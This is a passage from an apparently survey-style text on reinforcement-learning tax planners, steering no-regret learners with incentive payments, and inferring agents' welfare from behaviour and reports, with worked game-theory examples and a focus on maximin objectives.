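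The second objective is equality times productivity. Productivity is total income, and equality is 1 minus N/(N − 1) times the Gini index, where N is the number of agents. Multiplied out, this is a generalised Gini function of incomes, except that the richest agent's weight is zero. With four agents, the weights from poorest to richest are in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1 : 0. With two agents, the objective is twice the smaller income, so it is equivalent to maximin. It moves away from maximin as the number of agents grows, and with ten agents the poorest has only a fifth of the total weight. The objective also ignores effort, so an agent counts as better off when it earns slightly more, however much extra work that takes.

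### How much it gained

Zheng and colleagues first checked the revised method in a one-step economy of 100 agents that meets Saez's assumptions. The planner learned nearly the same schedule as the formula gives. In the building economy it did better than the formula:

| Version | Agents | Objective | Gain over the Saez schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4 | equality times productivity | 16% |
| 2021 | 4 | income-weighted welfare | 8% |
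| 2021 | 4 | equality times productivity | 12% |
| 2021 | 10 | income-weighted welfare | 2% |
| 2021 | 10 | equality times productivity | 8.6% |

They also compared the learned schedule with one based on US federal income tax. In 2020, the Saez schedule came second, so the gain over the federal schedule was larger than 16%. In 2021, the learned schedule beat the federal one in every setting except one with ten agents, where the difference in equality times productivity was not statistically significant.

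Which of the two standard tax schedules performs better depends on the objective. The Saez schedule always beats the federal one on income-weighted welfare, but often loses to it on equality times productivity, especially with ten agents. Saez's formula maximises a weighted sum of utilities, so it may not do well on the second measure. When a learned tax is said to beat "the best existing policy", which policy counts as best therefore depends on the objective used.

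The size of the gain also depends on how carefully the researchers tuned Saez's formula, the rival method. In 2020, Zheng and colleagues used regression to estimate the elasticity for the formula. In 2021, they instead searched for the elasticity that gave the formula the best results. In the four-agent economy, regression gives about 0.87, but the formula works best with about 3. This tuning may partly explain why the gain on equality times productivity fell from 16% to 12%, although other details changed too.

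The gap between 0.87 and 3 comes partly from trade. When the planner raises the rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins, only the most skilled agent pays it. But that agent buys fewer materials, so prices fall and the two least skilled agents earn less. Saez's formula leaves out this effect, and a higher elasticity partly makes up for the omission by lowering the rates. The effect matters a lot to a maximin planner because a tax on the rich can reduce the earnings of the poor, who gain only if the grant exceeds that loss.

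The agents also learned to avoid tax. Under schedules that tax very high incomes at lower rates than middle incomes, the richest agents alternated between high-income and low-income years, which reduced their total tax. They didn't do this under the federal schedule, whose rates rise with income.

None of the planners maximised the smallest return. In the nearest evidence, from 2020, the less skilled agents ended up with more coins under the learned tax schedule than under any of the others. Compared with no tax, the learned schedule raised equality by 47% and reduced output by 11%.

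### A test with people

Zheng and colleagues also tested one learned tax schedule with people recruited online. Groups of four played five-minute episodes and earned a bonus that depended on their final utility. In the first batch, with 58 participants, the learned schedule did about as well as the Saez and federal schedules on equality times productivity, and significantly better than no tax. In the second, with 51 participants, it did better than all three alternatives on income-weighted welfare.

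This is better evidence than another simulation would be, but it is limited. The researchers removed trading because no interface for it was usable enough, which also removed the mechanism that seems to make Saez's formula fail. They cut the income thresholds to a third because people produced less than the trained agents. They also dropped 14 of 125 episodes for low output. Many of these probably had connection problems, but taxes can also reduce output, so dropping them could make a schedule that discourages work look better than it is.

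### Objections

The simulated workers are the most obvious weakness. They can't emigrate, hide income, retrain or vote, so the planner never encounters these responses. They also all share one neural network and behave differently only because each has different information. *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that such choices make training efficient but may encourage economically rational behaviour. In the online test, some people blocked others from reaching materials, which the trained agents had not learned to do.

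The economies are also very small. With four agents, a bracket may contain only one, and the "top rate" is then a tax designed for that agent's skill. The learned schedules differ between maps and depend on which agents start near the materials. Zheng and colleagues see this as a sign that the method adapts well, but they also say that the results are not ready for real policy. Because the schedules vary this much, there is no reason to assume the rates would be right elsewhere.

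Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls the result "suggestive rather than decisive", because the ranking depends on the welfare function and on which behaviour the model leaves out. He adds that Zheng and colleagues don't say which equilibrium the training should reach or test whether a different starting point would lead to another one. If there are several equilibria, the staged training may be selecting among them, so part of the gain over Saez's formula could come from the training rather than the tax schedule.

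### Larger economies and language-model workers

The main successors build new economies instead of rerunning the original one, so they test the general approach but not the original margins. Rawat describes two by Mi and colleagues. TaxAI (2024) simulates households that work, save and consume in an economy calibrated to US data. Several learning methods beat older optimisation methods on welfare, and the households again learned to avoid tax. A 2025 extension handles 1,000 households by letting each respond to the population as a whole instead of to every other household individually. Its learned policy reached four times the output per person of the Saez schedule and nineteen times that of the 2022 federal schedule. No plausible change in income tax would multiply a real country's output by nineteen, so these figures probably mostly reflect how the simulated economy breaks down under the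 rival schedules. Output per person also doesn't measure how the poorest household fares.

Other researchers have replaced the trained workers with language models. *TaxAgent* (2025) uses them to simulate households, so that responses need not follow fixed rules. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses one small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, for both the 100 workers and the planner. Each worker has a written biography and a skill level drawn from US census data, and chooses how many hours to work. The planner reads a summary of past results and proposes changes to the tax rates, again aiming to maximise utility weighted by 1 divided by income.

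With seven tax brackets, the planner's schedule raised welfare 93% above its level under the federal schedule, while a schedule found by searching over nearby rates raised it 114%. The planner's schedule also did worse than Saez's formula in a version with three brackets and purely rational workers. Karten and colleagues claim in their abstract to improve on Saez, but these results show the opposite. The comparison isn't independent either, because both rival schedules started from the planner's solution and improved on it. The experiment does support the claim that a language model can find a fairly good schedule from written feedback alone.

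Training details still matter with language models. When Karten and colleagues removed the instruction to stick with schedules that had worked well, the planner's result fell from 85% of the best known welfare to 63%. Tax years of 8 or 16 steps gave results below 65%, compared with 90% for years of 128 steps, which leave workers time to adapt. The runs with short years were also much shorter overall, so less training may explain part of that difference.

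The welfare gain in the seven-bracket version is based on a utility measure that penalizes a worker if the language model judges that someone with that biography would be dissatisfied with the tax. An entrepreneur who sees high taxes as a punishment for success therefore counts as worse off under them, beyond the money lost. A maximin planner could then treat a rich person who resents taxes as the worst-off member of the group. Rawls measured advantage by primary goods partly to prevent that kind of result.

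Karten and colleagues also let workers elect the planner. With three workers, two of them kept voting each other into office, and the third ended up with about 25% less utility than the other two.

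## Steering agents whose way of learning is unknown

The look-ahead rule works because the planner can predict each agent's next update, but outside a simulation it usually can't. For example, a tax office doesn't know how taxpayers learn, and a trading platform rarely sees the code of the programs that trade on it. The table lists what a planner can assume about the agents, roughly from strongest to weakest. An agent's regret is how much more total reward its best fixed strategy would have earned.

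| Assumption about the agents | What else the planner needs | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| They follow gradients, with known policies and step sizes | the game | the best direction in which to change payments |
| The same, with policies estimated from actions | the game and the step sizes | the same, less accurately |
| They resemble simulated learners | a simulator | good test results, no proof |
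| They settle near some equilibrium | estimates of their rewards | a policy chosen for the worst such equilibrium |
| They follow one learning rule from a finite list | the game and a simulator for each rule | a final policy close to the target, if the list allows it |
| Their regret is small | the game and a bound on regret | the target in nearly every round |

The order is only rough, because some of these classes overlap without one containing the other.

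Estimating policies from actions, as Baumann and colleagues suggest, relaxes the strongest assumption only a little. The planner needs about 100 observations to estimate a probability of cooperation near one half to within about 0.05, and the agent keeps learning while the planner collects them. The planner also still needs to know the learning rule and the step size, because it can't predict what an agent will do next just from what the agent does now.

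### Practising on simulated learners

Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *The Good Shepherd*, train a planner in two nested loops. In the inner loop, simulated agents start with random policies and improve them by gradient ascent while the planner's policy stays fixed. In the outer loop, the planner adjusts its policy to raise the total reward it collects during the inner loop, including the early steps when the agents are still learning. One version traces this reward back through every update the agents made. Another, which needs no access to the agents' gradients, runs many inner loops with slightly different planner policies and moves towards the ones that did best.

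The first tests of the method used 12 two-player games, in which the trained agent was one of the players and maximised its own return. While its opponent took 50 learning steps, the agent matched the best of several fixed strategies, such as tit-for-tat, in 11 games and did significantly better in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This shows that the method can influence what others learn, but here the agent used that influence for its own benefit, not the group's.

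The test closer to welfare used Koster and colleagues' investment game. The planner divided the common fund and tried to maximise the players' average return. It did better than the standard rules both with simulated agents and with 236 groups of people, who played ten rounds under each rule. The evidence from people is weaker than the number of groups suggests, because the experimenters substituted random actions when someone dropped out and later removed them from the analysis, which excluded 39% of the responses.

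Using the average as the goal also limits what this result can show. In the test with people, the endowments were 1, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, so no rule could produce an average above 0.88. The libertarian rule, which returns 1.6 times each player's own contribution, reaches 0.88 once the players have learned to contribute everything, so any advantage over it must come from faster learning. A maximin planner would have more to gain, because the libertarian rule leaves the poorest player with 0.48, while an equal split of the full fund would give everybody 0.88 if the players still contributed.

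Balaguer and colleagues say they make no assumption about how the other agents learn, but their simulator includes one, because all the simulated agents use gradient ascent. A planner trained this way is not guaranteed to work with agents that adapt differently, although the test with people is some evidence that it can.

### Planning for the worst response

A simulator usually gives the planner one response to each policy, but real agents may settle on another. Zhao, Trott and colleagues addressed this in *Learning to Play General-Sum Games against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents* (2023). Their planner considers a set of possible responses to each policy and chooses the policy that does best on the planner's objective under its worst response. For example, in the Stag Hunt with rewards of 4 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, both outcomes are equilibria, so such a planner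 would judge not intervening by the mutual defection outcome.

The set contains the coarse correlated equilibria, which are patterns of joint play in which no agent would gain by switching to one fixed action throughout. The long-run average play of agents with vanishing regret has this property. Zhao and colleagues add to the set patterns in which an agent could gain a little by switching, which covers agents that optimise imperfectly or whose rewards differ slightly from the planner's estimates.

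Finding the worst response is NP-hard in general. It is easier in smooth games, where a mathematical condition limits how much selfish behaviour can harm the group. In congestion games with linear delays, which are smooth, Zhao and colleagues can efficiently find a response at least about 40% as harmful as the worst. For larger problems, they replace this procedure, which has a proven guarantee, with ordinary reinforcement learning. In the simulated economy of the AI Economist, the resulting taxes raised welfare by up to 15%, even with types of taxpayers not included in the planner's training.

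This robust planner maximises a minimum over the agents' possible behaviour, not over their returns, so its welfare function can just as well be utilitarian. If it uses maximin welfare, it takes both minimums, judging each policy by the response that leaves the worst-off agent with the lowest return.

### A known list of learning rules

A planner may know that its agents follow one of several learning rules without knowing which. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2024) considers agents whose next policies depend only on their current policies and current rewards. This includes many gradient methods but excludes agents that average over their whole history.

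The planner knows the game and has a simulator for every learning rule on a finite list that includes the true one. It gets only one run with the real agents and can't reset them, so it has to identify their rule while steering them. Suppose the list contains two rules, one for fast learners and one for slow learners. The planner can offer a bonus, see how much the agents change their strategies, and set the next payments accordingly.

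Before meeting the real agents, the planner searches in simulation for a strategy that responds to everything observed so far. The score of a strategy, averaged over the rules on the list, is

β × (value of the agents' final policies) − (total payments),

where β sets how much the outcome matters relative to the money. Let n be the number of rules on the list. Huang and colleagues prove that if some strategy can bring the agents to within ε/n of the best final value under every rule, the strategy with the highest score brings them to within slightly more than ε, provided β is large enough. No other strategy does at least as well on both cost and outcome under every rule and better under one. With a long list the planner can't compute this strategy exactly, so it first explores to identify the rule and then steers.

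Knowing the agents' learning rule can save the planner a lot of money. The running example is a Stag Hunt in which both agents get 5 if they hunt and 2 if they gather, while a lone hunter gets 0 and a lone gatherer 4. If one agent hunts with probability c, the other gains 2 − 3c by gathering instead of hunting. Gradient learners therefore drift towards hunting once both probabilities exceed two thirds, and the planner can stop paying. A limited sum is enough to make them cooperate permanently, but not enough for some other agents with small regret.

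### The steering problem

*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2024) assumes only that each agent's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Regret is the total reward an agent has lost compared with playing its best fixed strategy, counting the planner's payments as part of the reward. Many standard algorithms keep regret to about √T over T rounds, which is about 100 units after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round. The agents may use different algorithms or even choose their actions together.

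The planner knows the game, a bound on regret, and a target, which is an equilibrium of the game without payments. It first needs a target in which every agent has a definite action. In every round it offers each agent a payment that may depend on what all the agents do, the agents act, and the planner pays. Payments can't be negative, so it can't fine anybody. Steering succeeds if it meets two requirements as the number of rounds grows:

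- the average payment per round to every agent goes to zero
- the share of rounds with any outcome other than the target goes to zero.

The task would be trivial if payments were unlimited, because the planner could buy whatever behaviour it wanted. But agents who receive no payments may settle on the wrong equilibrium. In a Stag Hunt example from Zhang, Farina and colleagues, ordinary learners reach the worse equilibrium from three of four starting points.

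### Why a fixed total is not enough

Zhang, Farina and colleagues prove that no fixed total budget is enough to steer all agents with small regret. The planner therefore can't rely on paying until the agents reach the target and then stopping, which works in the Stag Hunt with gradient learners.

Their proof uses a game in which two agents only need to choose the same action, A or B, and the planner wants B. Suppose it has a total of 100 to spend. The agents can behave as follows:

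1. For the first 10,000 rounds, they play any equilibrium of the game with the current payments, so they build up no regret.
2. After that, they both play A whenever this is an equilibrium with the payments on offer.
3. If it isn't, the planner must be offering more than half a unit for some combination of actions, and they play that combination and collect the money.

The third case can occur at most 200 times before the money runs out. Each occurrence adds at most one unit of regret on a suitable scale, so total regret never exceeds 200, which is within an allowance of 2√T from round 10,000 onwards. After the first 10,000 rounds, the agents play A whenever the third case does not occur. The planner therefore fails, even though the agents have small regret and have taken all the money.

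The general reason is that the agents' permitted regret keeps growing, so any fixed sum eventually becomes small enough by comparison for them to ignore.

### How the average payment can vanish

The planner can succeed if its total spending is allowed to grow, but more slowly than the number of rounds. Zhang, Farina and colleagues give a payment rule for one-step games in which all rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent that plays its part of the target gets a small bonus α, plus 1 more if some other agent deviates.

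The Stag Hunt with R = 4, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 1 shows why this works. Dividing its rewards by 4 gives 1, 0, 0.75 and 0.25. With α = 0.1, an agent's options are:

| The other agent | Stag, before payment | Payment for Stag | Stag, in total | Hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hunts stag | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.75 |
| hunts hare | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.25 |

Stag is now better whatever the other agent does. The same is true of any target that is an equilibrium. If the others all follow the target, no agent can gain by deviating, and the bonus makes following it strictly better. If someone else deviates, an agent loses at most 1 by following the target, and the extra payment covers that loss.

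Because of the bonus, every round in which an agent deviates adds at least α to its regret. Its regret is limited, so it can deviate in at most roughly the regret bound divided by α rounds. The planner owes the large payment of 1 only in rounds when somebody deviates, so that payment becomes rare too. In the long run, the planner pays little more than α per round.

A smaller α costs less but also gives the agents less reason to follow the target, so they deviate more often. The best compromise makes α shrink as the planned number of rounds grows. For two agents with regret of √T on the paper's scale, the theorem gives these limits:

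| Rounds | Bonus α | Share of rounds off target, at most | Average payment per agent, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.28 | 28% | 0.57 |
| 1 million | 0.09 | 9% | 0.18 |
| 100 million | 0.03 | 3% | 0.06 |

Both limits fall in proportion to T^(−1/4), so halving them takes 16 times as many rounds. The total permitted per agent still rises, from about 5,700 over 10,000 rounds to 5.7 million over 100 million rounds. These are worst-case figures, and the proofs are not optimized for small constants. Even so, the guarantee suits automated markets with millions of rounds better than a tax that changes once a year.

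Steering is harder in games with several moves if the planner sees only the moves the agents make and not what they would have done in situations that never arose. Suppose everyone hunts hare and the planner wants to reward an agent's willingness to hunt stag. If the planner pays in a situation that also occurs when everyone hunts stag, it must keep paying forever. Situations that don't occur when everyone hunts stag may be very rare while everyone hunts hare, so a payment there has to be very large to change anyone's behaviour. Zhang, Farina and colleagues prove that no fixed cap on the payment per round is high enough for steering to work in all such games. If the cap may rise with the number of rounds, T, steering works, but the average payment falls only in proportion to T^(−1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as many rounds.

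Zhang, Farina and colleagues give a game in which vanishing payments alone can't steer agents to the best random equilibrium. If the planner can also recommend actions, it can steer agents to any outcome in which none of them would gain by ignoring its recommendation.

### Targets that need payments for ever

Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is not an equilibrium, so the costless result doesn't apply to it. With T = 4 and R = 3, each agent gains 1 by defecting against a cooperator, so the planner has to pay each of them at least 1 in every round, however long they have cooperated.

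In *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty*, Widmer, Huang and He (2025) study this case for mean-field games, which model very large populations of interchangeable agents. An agent's reward may depend on how the whole population is distributed over states and actions, but not on any single other agent. The planner knows neither the agents' rewards nor how their actions change the state.

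The planner therefore has to learn the environment while steering. It keeps a set of models that fit the data and steers the population towards the policy with the highest value under any of them. If that policy turns out not to be good, the data show which models were wrong. The agents need time to adapt, so the planner changes its target rarely, only when the number of observations of some action in some state has doubled.

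The agents must now keep their regret small over every stretch of rounds, not just over those that start at the first round. Otherwise, an agent that had done well under an earlier target could ignore a new one for a long time without exceeding its limit on overall regret.

If the agents have no rewards of their own, both the average payment and the average distance from the best outcome go to zero. If they do have rewards, Widmer and colleagues compare the planner's spending with a baseline in which the planner pays the difference between the highest possible reward and what each action already earns. This makes all actions equally attractive, so a small extra payment can steer agents toward one of them. Spending per round approaches this baseline rather than zero.

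Once everyone cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the baseline pays 1 for cooperating and nothing for defecting, which is the smallest payment that works without fines. In other games, it can pay more than necessary. In the concert game, where the highest reward is 4, it would pay each agent 2 per round to keep both at Stravinsky, although neither has a reason to leave. Widmer and colleagues acknowledge that cheaper rules may exist.

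Fines would change this conclusion. If the planner can threaten every defector with a fine of more than 1, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium, and the planner pays nothing as long as nobody defects. Baumann and colleagues' planner learned to do this in one-step games. Banning negative payments is realistic where agents can leave, but the ban is why such targets need payments forever.

### Learning what the agents want

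Most of these methods require the planner to know the agents' rewards. Whether the planner can learn those rewards from the agents' behaviour depends on its ability to pay them.

*Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) considers a player that can influence a no-regret learner only through its own moves. The player's benchmark is what it could earn by committing to one fixed strategy, possibly random, if the learner responded as well as it could. Earlier work showed that a player who knows the learner's payoffs can get arbitrarily close to this benchmark under mild conditions. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar prove that without this knowledge, no method can do so against every no-regret learner. Their proof uses two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. For any method, some no-regret learner makes the player fall short of the benchmark by a fixed amount per round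 in one of the two games, because the learner's behaviour doesn't reveal its payoffs accurately enough.

Steering becomes possible again if the player knows more about the learning rule. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar prove this for learners that have two actions and always move towards the better one, and for a common family of gradient methods with known step sizes. In both cases, the player estimates the payoffs, then commits to a strategy that allows for errors in the estimate.

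With payments, the planner doesn't need to know the agents' learning rule. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* how to learn the payoffs of any no-regret agents. Suppose a single agent gets 0.7 from one action and 0.3 from another, and the planner doesn't know this. The planner starts by paying 1 for either action. After each round, it lowers the payment for the action the agent chose and raises the other by the same amount. If the agent keeps choosing the first action, that action soon becomes less attractive than the second. Over time the payments average 0.8 and 1.2, which make both actions worth 1.5. The payments then differ by 0.4, which is also the difference between the payoffs.

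The simpler method of raising the payment for the second action until the agent switches fails. A no-regret agent that has already done much better than any fixed action can ignore a new offer for many rounds and still have small regret. The gradual method averages over the whole history, so it doesn't depend on when the agent reacts.

With several agents, the planner studies them one at a time. It signals to the others which actions to take and pays them enough to comply, then learns how the remaining agent ranks its own actions. It repeats this for every combination of the others' actions. Halving the error takes about four times as many rounds, and the number of rounds also grows with the number of joint actions. The total payment grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

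The planner learns only how an agent's payoff differs between that agent's own actions. This is enough to predict and steer the agent's behaviour, but not to tell which agent is worst off.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues then use the estimates to steer the agents. Their planner maximises its own benefit minus the payments, so it may keep paying forever if the benefit is large enough. They prove that its average result approaches the best that any planner could guarantee against no-regret agents, even a planner that knew the game from the start.

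The welfare function affects whether lasting payments look worthwhile. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation costs the planner 2 per round in payments. Cooperation raises the sum of returns from 2 to 6, so a planner that subtracts payments from the sum gains 2 and should pay. But it raises the smallest return only from 1 to 3, so a planner that subtracts the payments from the minimum gains nothing. The results differ because the minimum counts only one agent's gain, while the planner pays both agents. A maximin planner therefore has to decide how much money a unit of the minimum is worth.

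The words "no regret" can also describe the planner, as in *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026). The paper assumes that agents have private costs and play the equilibrium of whatever incentives the planner sets, apart from noise. The planner offers each agent a fixed price per unit of its action. If an agent's cost of doing x units is x²/2, for example, a price of 3 makes it choose x = 3. The planner learns the costs by alternating between test prices and the prices that seem best so far, and its average squared loss relative to a fully informed planner goes to zero. The paper assumes less about what agents want than Zhang, Farina and colleagues do, but much more about how agents behave.

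### Where maximin comes in

A planner that knows the game can compute the target that maximises its welfare function W before it interacts with the agents, and then steer them to it. For example, if W is the smallest expected return, the planner can find the target with the linear programme. To keep average payments close to zero, it also has to restrict the search to equilibria.

The payment rule depends on the target and the bonus but not on W. In the concert game, a utilitarian planner sets Bach as the target and a maximin planner sets Stravinsky. Both are equilibria, so both planners have the same guarantees on payments and on the share of rounds off target. A planner that maximises Nash welfare wants a fair coin to decide between the two, so it also has to send the agents a shared recommendation.

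In other games, the choice of W changes how much the planner must pay because it changes the target. In Demir and colleagues' example with the previously convicted prisoner, a utilitarian planner wants both prisoners to cooperate. Each would gain a year by defecting, so the planner has to compensate both in every round. A maximin planner wants the first prisoner to cooperate and the second to defect. Only the first has a reason to deviate, so the lasting payment is half as large. If either planner required payments to vanish over time, it would have to accept mutual defection, the game's only equilibrium.

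Zhang, Farina and colleagues also give a method that finds the best equilibrium while steering, so the planner doesn't need to do a large computation in advance. The method requires an objective that scores each outcome and averages the scores. The expected smallest return has this form, because the planner can score each outcome by its lowest return. A planner that wants to maximize the smallest expected return has to compute the target first or find another method, because that objective isn't an average of outcome scores.

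Widmer and colleagues' method can use any function of the population's behaviour as its objective if the function doesn't change too abruptly, so the objective can be a minimum. But the main form of the method requires the planner to know this function from the start, and a maximin planner's function depends on rewards the planner is still trying to learn.

### When the assumptions fail

The payment rule for one-step games can work even when some assumptions about the agents are wrong. It makes the target the best choice whatever the others do, so it also works with agents that respond only to the latest round, as long as they notice the bonus. Over long periods they may not, because the bonus shrinks. An agent that ignores differences below 0.1 has no reason to respond to the bonus of 0.09 in the million-round example. Huang and colleagues object to the no-regret assumption itself, because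 keeping regret small usually requires careful use of the whole history, while people tend to rely too much on recent experience.

A single agent that never follows the target can be expensive. The rule counts its behavior as a deviation in every round, so the planner pays each of the other agents more than 1 per round. With ten agents, that is more than 9 units per round, indefinitely. The others still follow the target, but this may no longer be what the planner wants. If one agent in the Stag Hunt always hunts hare, the other gets 0 before payments by hunting stag, but would get 1 by hunting hare. Steering therefore raises the sum of these payoffs from 2 to 3 but lowers the minimum from 1 to 0. A maximin planner would do better to detect such an agent and change the target.

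Agents can also exploit the compensation. Suppose that three agents each get 0.5 for the target action and 0.3 for another action, whatever the others do. If they take turns deviating, the two that stay on target each collect an extra 1. Leaving out the small bonus, each agent averages 1.1 per round instead of 0.5, and the planner wastes 2 per round on compensation. These agents don't have small regret, because each would have earned more by staying on target when it was its turn to deviate. The theorem therefore excludes them, but they earn more than the agents it covers. Regret compares what an agent earned with what it could have earned if the others' actions had stayed the same, so it doesn't measure what agents could gain by colluding. Copies of one program or agents with the same owner might well learn to do this, so a planner that relies on regret bounds should watch for such patterns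 and cap the compensation.

The experiments described here tested these steering methods on people, simulated learners or standard algorithms, but not on language-model agents. The language-model workers that Karten and colleagues taxed did respond to incentives, but nobody derived a bound on their regret. A language model with fixed weights can adapt only through what is in its context, so it may lose access to parts of a long history. Two models may also respond quite differently to the same bonus. Before using a no-regret guarantee, a planner would have to measure the regret of such agents over many rounds, including rounds in which the payments change.

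## Knowing who is worst off: what behaviour and reports reveal

A planner can steer no-regret learners without knowing how they learn, because payments that make the target each agent's best choice work on all such learners. But the planner needs to know how well the agents are doing to choose the target, and no similar method removes that need. If the target is badly chosen, the payments will steer agents to it just as reliably.

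### Two things that choices don't show

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1, the first agent's expected return is

V_1 = 1 − p_1 + 3p_2,

where p_1 and p_2 are the two agents' probabilities of cooperating. The first agent controls only p_1, and a planner can discover that cooperating costs it 1 by varying a payment for cooperation. But the first agent gets the gain of 3 from the other's cooperation whether or not it cooperates itself, so the gain never affects its choice. If the gain were 0, the agent would still defect without payment and would still cooperate for slightly more than 1.

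This is why such gains stay hidden when Zhang, Chen and colleagues use payments to learn payoffs. They consider their estimates sufficient for most practical purposes because games that differ only in these gains have the same equilibria, but the estimates aren't enough for choosing a target by its welfare.

Behaviour also doesn't reveal whether a constant has been added to an agent's reward. For example, subtracting 5 from the first agent's reward in every outcome changes none of its choices. Both agents behave identically in all three games in the table.

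| Game | Both defect | Both cooperate | Best for the sum | Best for maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | (1, 1) | (3, 3) | both cooperate | both cooperate |
| The other's cooperation brings 0 instead of 3 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | both defect | both defect |
| As above, but the first agent always has 5 less | (−4, 1) | (−2, 3) | both cooperate | only the second cooperates, (−1, 0) |

A utilitarian planner has to distinguish the first game from the second. If each agent gains k from the other's cooperation, the total return is 2 + (k − 1)(p_1 + p_2), so cooperation raises the total only if k is above 1. This planner can ignore the constant because it adds the same amount to the total in every outcome. A maximin planner needs to know both k and the constant. In the third game, the first agent is worse off than the second even when it exploits the second, so the maximin planner should allow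 the exploitation.

A planner can learn k by giving the first agent a choice that affects what the second one does. For example, it can offer to make the second agent cooperate if the first pays for it, and the first should accept any price below 3. Repeated play can reveal something similar. Against a partner that copies its last move, an agent that cooperates loses 1 now and gains 3 one step later, so it should cooperate if its discount factor is above one third. If k were 0, it should never cooperate. But a planner can't count on this behaviour if it knows only that the agents have small regret, because regret takes the other agents' actions as given.

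The constant is harder to uncover because it is part of every outcome the agent can choose. The only choice that depends on it is whether to leave the game, and this reveals only how the agent's return compares with its outside option. An agent with a return of 10 and an outside option worth 9 would pay up to 1 to stay. One with a return of 2 and an outside option worth −5 would pay up to 7, although it is worse off. A planner can therefore learn from such offers the gains over the outside option that it needs for Nash welfare, but not the levels that it needs for maximin.

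### A test for socially optimal play

Snow and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Data-Driven Mechanism Design via Multi-Agent Revealed Preferences*, claim that a planner can steer agents to a social optimum, meaning an outcome that maximises the sum of utilities, by observing only their actions. The planner doesn't know the utilities or ask about them.

They start from a test for a single shopper that the economist Sydney Afriat published in 1967. If the shopper buys basket A on a day when basket B is cheaper, and B on a day when A is cheaper, no fixed preferences that favour more of each good can explain both purchases. Afriat showed that if a set of purchases contains no such contradiction, either directly or through a chain of baskets, then some utility function explains all of them.

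In Snow and Krishnamurthy's version, the planner limits what each agent can do, observes the agents' strategies, and repeats this under different limits. For each agent, it then looks for numbers u_t and positive numbers λ_t, one pair for each observation t, such that

u_s − u_t ≤ λ_t g_t(x_s) for every pair of observations s and t.

Here x_s is the agent's strategy in observation s, and g_t(x_s) is positive if that strategy would have broken the limits in observation t and negative if it would have stayed strictly within them. Snow and Krishnamurthy prove that such numbers exist exactly when the observed play maximises the sum for some concave utility functions. If they don't exist, the planner calculates the Pareto gap, which is how much it would have to relax the inequalities to satisfy them. It tries two slightly different versions of its rules, compares their gaps and moves towards the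 version with the smaller gap. With enough observations, this process converges to the smallest gap possible under any version of the rules.

A gap of zero shows only that *some* utilities would make the agents' play optimal, and these may differ greatly from the agents' actual utilities. Suppose two firms each produce as much as the planner's cap allows. Because of pollution, each firm's true return is its own output minus twice the other's. The total return is then minus the combined output, so the best outcome is for both to produce nothing. But if each firm cared only about its own output, producing up to the cap would be optimal for both. The observed behaviour is consistent with those utilities, so the gap is zero even though the total return is as low as the caps allow.

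This can happen because the inequalities treat each agent separately. The utilities that Snow and Krishnamurthy construct in their proof depend only on an agent's own actions, so they leave out any harm or benefit from other agents' actions. Their conclusion that rules with a zero gap produce socially optimal play therefore holds for the constructed utilities, but not necessarily for the true ones. A positive gap is more informative because it rules out every set of utilities of the assumed kind.

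The test also can't help a planner choose between welfare functions. Under the constructed utilities, every agent simultaneously gets the best result its limits allow. The observed play therefore maximises both the minimum utility and the sum of utilities, so data that pass the test for one welfare function also pass it for the other.

### Paying for honest reports

A planner that cannot infer the agents' returns from their choices can ask for them, but agents may lie if their answers affect what they get. For a planner that maximises the sum, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism solves this problem. Agents report how much each outcome is worth to them, and the planner chooses the outcome with the highest total. It then charges each agent for the loss its presence causes the others:

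payment = (the others' best possible total without the agent) − (the others' total in the chosen outcome).

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives an example with two items, A and B, and three bidders. The first bidder values A at 6, the second values B at 5, and the third values the pair at 9 but has no use for a single item. Selling A to the first and B to the second gives a total value of 11, which is more than the 9 from selling both to the third. The first bidder pays 4 because the others get 5 but could have had 9 without it. By the same reasoning, the second pays 3. The third pays nothing because its presence doesn't change what the others get.

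| First bidder's report for A | What it gets | Payment | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | nothing | 0 | 0 |
| 6 (the truth) | A | 4 | 2 |
| 20 | A | 4 | 2 |

Lying doesn't help the third bidder either. If it reported 12, it would win both items but pay 11 for a pair worth 9.

Honesty is optimal because an agent's return is its own value for the outcome plus the others' reported values, minus an amount that its report cannot change. Its return is therefore highest when the planner chooses the outcome that maximises the sum of those values, which the planner will do if the agent reports truthfully.

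Such reports can reveal what behaviour in the Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't. If the agents report their values for all four outcomes, the planner learns that each agent values the other's cooperation at 3, so it chooses mutual cooperation. Each agent pays 1 and keeps 2, which is more than it gets from mutual defection. (The planner still has to steer the agents to cooperate, since it can't choose their actions.) If the other's cooperation were worth 0, the agents would report that too, and the planner would choose mutual defection. But VCG doesn't reveal the constant. If the first agent adds 5 to, or subtracts 5 from, all its reported values, the outcome and payments don't change.

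Some lies also leave an agent's return unchanged, which matters when agents learn what to report. The first bidder gets the same return from any report above 4, so a learner that always faces the same rivals has no reason to settle on 6. Agents can also gain by lying together. If the first two bidders both report 9, each gets its item for free, because neither appears to take anything from the others. The planner usually can't make the payments add up to zero, as Yan and colleagues require, without giving the agents new reasons to lie.

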